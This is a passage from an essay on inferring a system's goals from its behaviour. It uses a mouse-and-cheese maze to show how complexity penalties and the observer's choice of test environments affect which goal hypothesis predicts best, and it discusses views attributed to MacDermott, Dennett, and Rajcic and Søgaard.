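| Ice changed (p = 0.25) | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Cheese moved (q = 0.1) | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Same chance of cheese on both sides | 50% | 80% | 80% |

In the original setting, all three hypotheses predict the mouse's choices 0.19 nats per round better than a coin toss. Now suppose the mouse learns of each change and behaves as the cheese hypothesis predicts. Averaged over the three new settings, the gain over a coin toss is 0.13 nats per round for the cheese hypothesis, −0.22 for the square and −0.50 for the habit. The last two are negative because those hypotheses assign high probability to the wrong choices.

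The requirement of equal complexity matters because an observer can otherwise rescue any hypothesis by adding exceptions. For example, the observer could say that the system prefers one square, but that this preference changes whenever the cheese moves. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as one way to stop observers fitting a goal to any behaviour. But how complex a hypothesis looks depends on the language used to state it. A language with a single word for "the square that usually has the cheese" would make the changing preference look simple.

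The choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, provided the hypotheses make different predictions. Once the cheese has moved, each round favours the cheese hypothesis over the square hypothesis by 0.83 nats on average, so about 12 rounds would offset a penalty of 10 nats. But if two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, no data can distinguish them. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about which is true.

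The observer's choice of environments can also hide a difference between hypotheses. If the observer changes only the ice, for example, distinguishing the end from the subgoal doesn't improve the predictions. But if the right hypothesis gives the true probabilities in every environment, no choice of environments can make a wrong one predict better on average.

This protection disappears when none of the hypotheses is entirely right. Suppose a mouse follows the cheese in lit rooms but heads for the right-hand square in the dark. If observers test it by moving the cheese, the cheese hypothesis will do better when most of the rooms are lit, and the square hypothesis when most are dark. Two careful observers could disagree about the mouse's goal just because they used different rooms. A hypothesis that accounted for the light would predict the mouse's behavior better than either, but the observers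 would have to test the mouse in both kinds of room to discover it.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how systems behave in realistic simulations, without first defining or detecting goals. They admit that such simulations may become outdated as people use AI systems in new ways. A simulation's designers also have to choose its environments, and they need some hypothesis about the system to predict what it will do in other environments.

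A developer would naturally choose the environments that the system is likely to encounter in use, but these may be the ones where ends and subgoals are hardest to tell apart. A trading program, for instance, will normally operate in environments where money is useful.
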